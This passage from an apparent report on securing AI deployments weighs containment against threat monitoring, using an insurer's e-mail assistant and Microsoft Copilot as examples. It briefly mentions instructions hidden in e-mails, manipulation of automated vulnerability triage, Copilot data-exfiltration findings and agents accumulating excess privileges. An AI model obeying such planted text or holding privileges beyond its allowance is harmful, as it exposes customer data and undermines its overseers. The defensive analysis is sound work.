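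AI can also help assess findings if used with care. Erick Galinkin of the chip company NVIDIA warned the forum that models tend to overstate severity when asked for a single score. They do better when they rate each CVSS attribute against written criteria. He also noted that attackers can manipulate automated triage. Vulnerability reports are text from strangers, so a model that reads them needs the same limits as the insurer's e-mail assistant.

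### Would it be better to design for compromise?

A critic could accept all these figures and still conclude that organisations should narrow permissions instead of tracking threats. If attackers exploit some flaws before anyone discloses them, even an organisation that reads every advisory will sometimes be too late. Limiting what a system can reach also works against attacks that nobody has heard of. The insurer's barrier would have blocked the manipulated requests even if no one there had read a researcher's report. The organisation with 40 use cases spends about 77 hours a month on matching and reviews, which is more than 900 hours a year that it could spend on narrowing permissions.

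Security specialists give this argument considerable support. David C advises designers to assume that an attacker controls every tool the model can call. Rapid7 argues that the central question for security chiefs is now how well they reduce exposure beforehand, rather than how fast they respond. Copilot's history also supports the argument, because researchers kept finding new ways to get data out after Microsoft had closed old ones. A customer that had limited what Copilot could search would have had less data at risk each time.

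However, containment depends on assumptions that can also stop being true. The insurer's barrier protects customers only while the vendor leaves it switched on, its code has no exploitable fault and employees select the right record. Copilot's sandbox failed in this way against ReLeak. The World Economic Forum warns that AI agents can accumulate more privileges than they need and recommends continuous verification and audit trails alongside strict access rules.

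An attacker can also bypass a barrier. Kutscher describes intruders who break into software vendors, steal keys and access tokens, and use them to enter customers' systems. The insurer's barrier wouldn't stop a thief who held the vendor's key to the policy database. The insurer would need news of the breach, or an alert about unusual access, to know to replace the key. Containment also doesn't correct a wrong answer about cover or reveal that a provider has changed its data terms.

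The critic is right that narrowing access should come first, because it makes many later findings harmless and leaves less to monitor. Before the insurer had its barrier, it needed to review the assistant whenever someone found a new way to hide instructions in an e-mail. Now it mainly needs to know whether its five recorded assumptions still hold. Good containment and a yearly check may be enough for a tool that summarises public manuals and can't send anything out, but an assistant with access to customer records needs more frequent checks.

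### Does monitoring reduce incidents?

Neither Rao and colleagues nor the two surveys show that monitoring or triggered review reduces incidents. The surveys count practices, and simply comparing these with reported breaches would be misleading. In DSIT's survey, 91% of large businesses had taken at least one step to identify cyber risks, compared with 52% of all businesses. Yet 69% of large businesses reported a breach or attack, compared with 43% overall. Large businesses are more attractive targets and probably detect more of the breaches and attacks they experience. Better monitoring can therefore increase recorded incidents while reducing harm.

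A convincing study would need to compare large groups of similar organisations with and without triggered reviews. About 3% of UK businesses suffer a cyber crime other than phishing each year. Researchers would need about 1,500 businesses in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 3% to 1.5%. If only a tenth of those crimes involved AI systems, they would need nearly 16,000 businesses in each group to detect a halving of the AI-related crimes.

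Following the same organisations over time would help separate the effect of monitoring from differences in size. The UK government's *Cyber security longitudinal survey* examined changes in security practices and behaviour, but it was not designed to study AI deployments.

A single deployer will never have enough incidents to determine how well its monitoring works, but it can measure how quickly it notices a change. The insurer could ask its vendor to alter a harmless setting on an unannounced date, then count the days until someone reports it. With its new weekly test e-mail, the insurer should notice a switch to automatic sending within five working days, compared with nine before.
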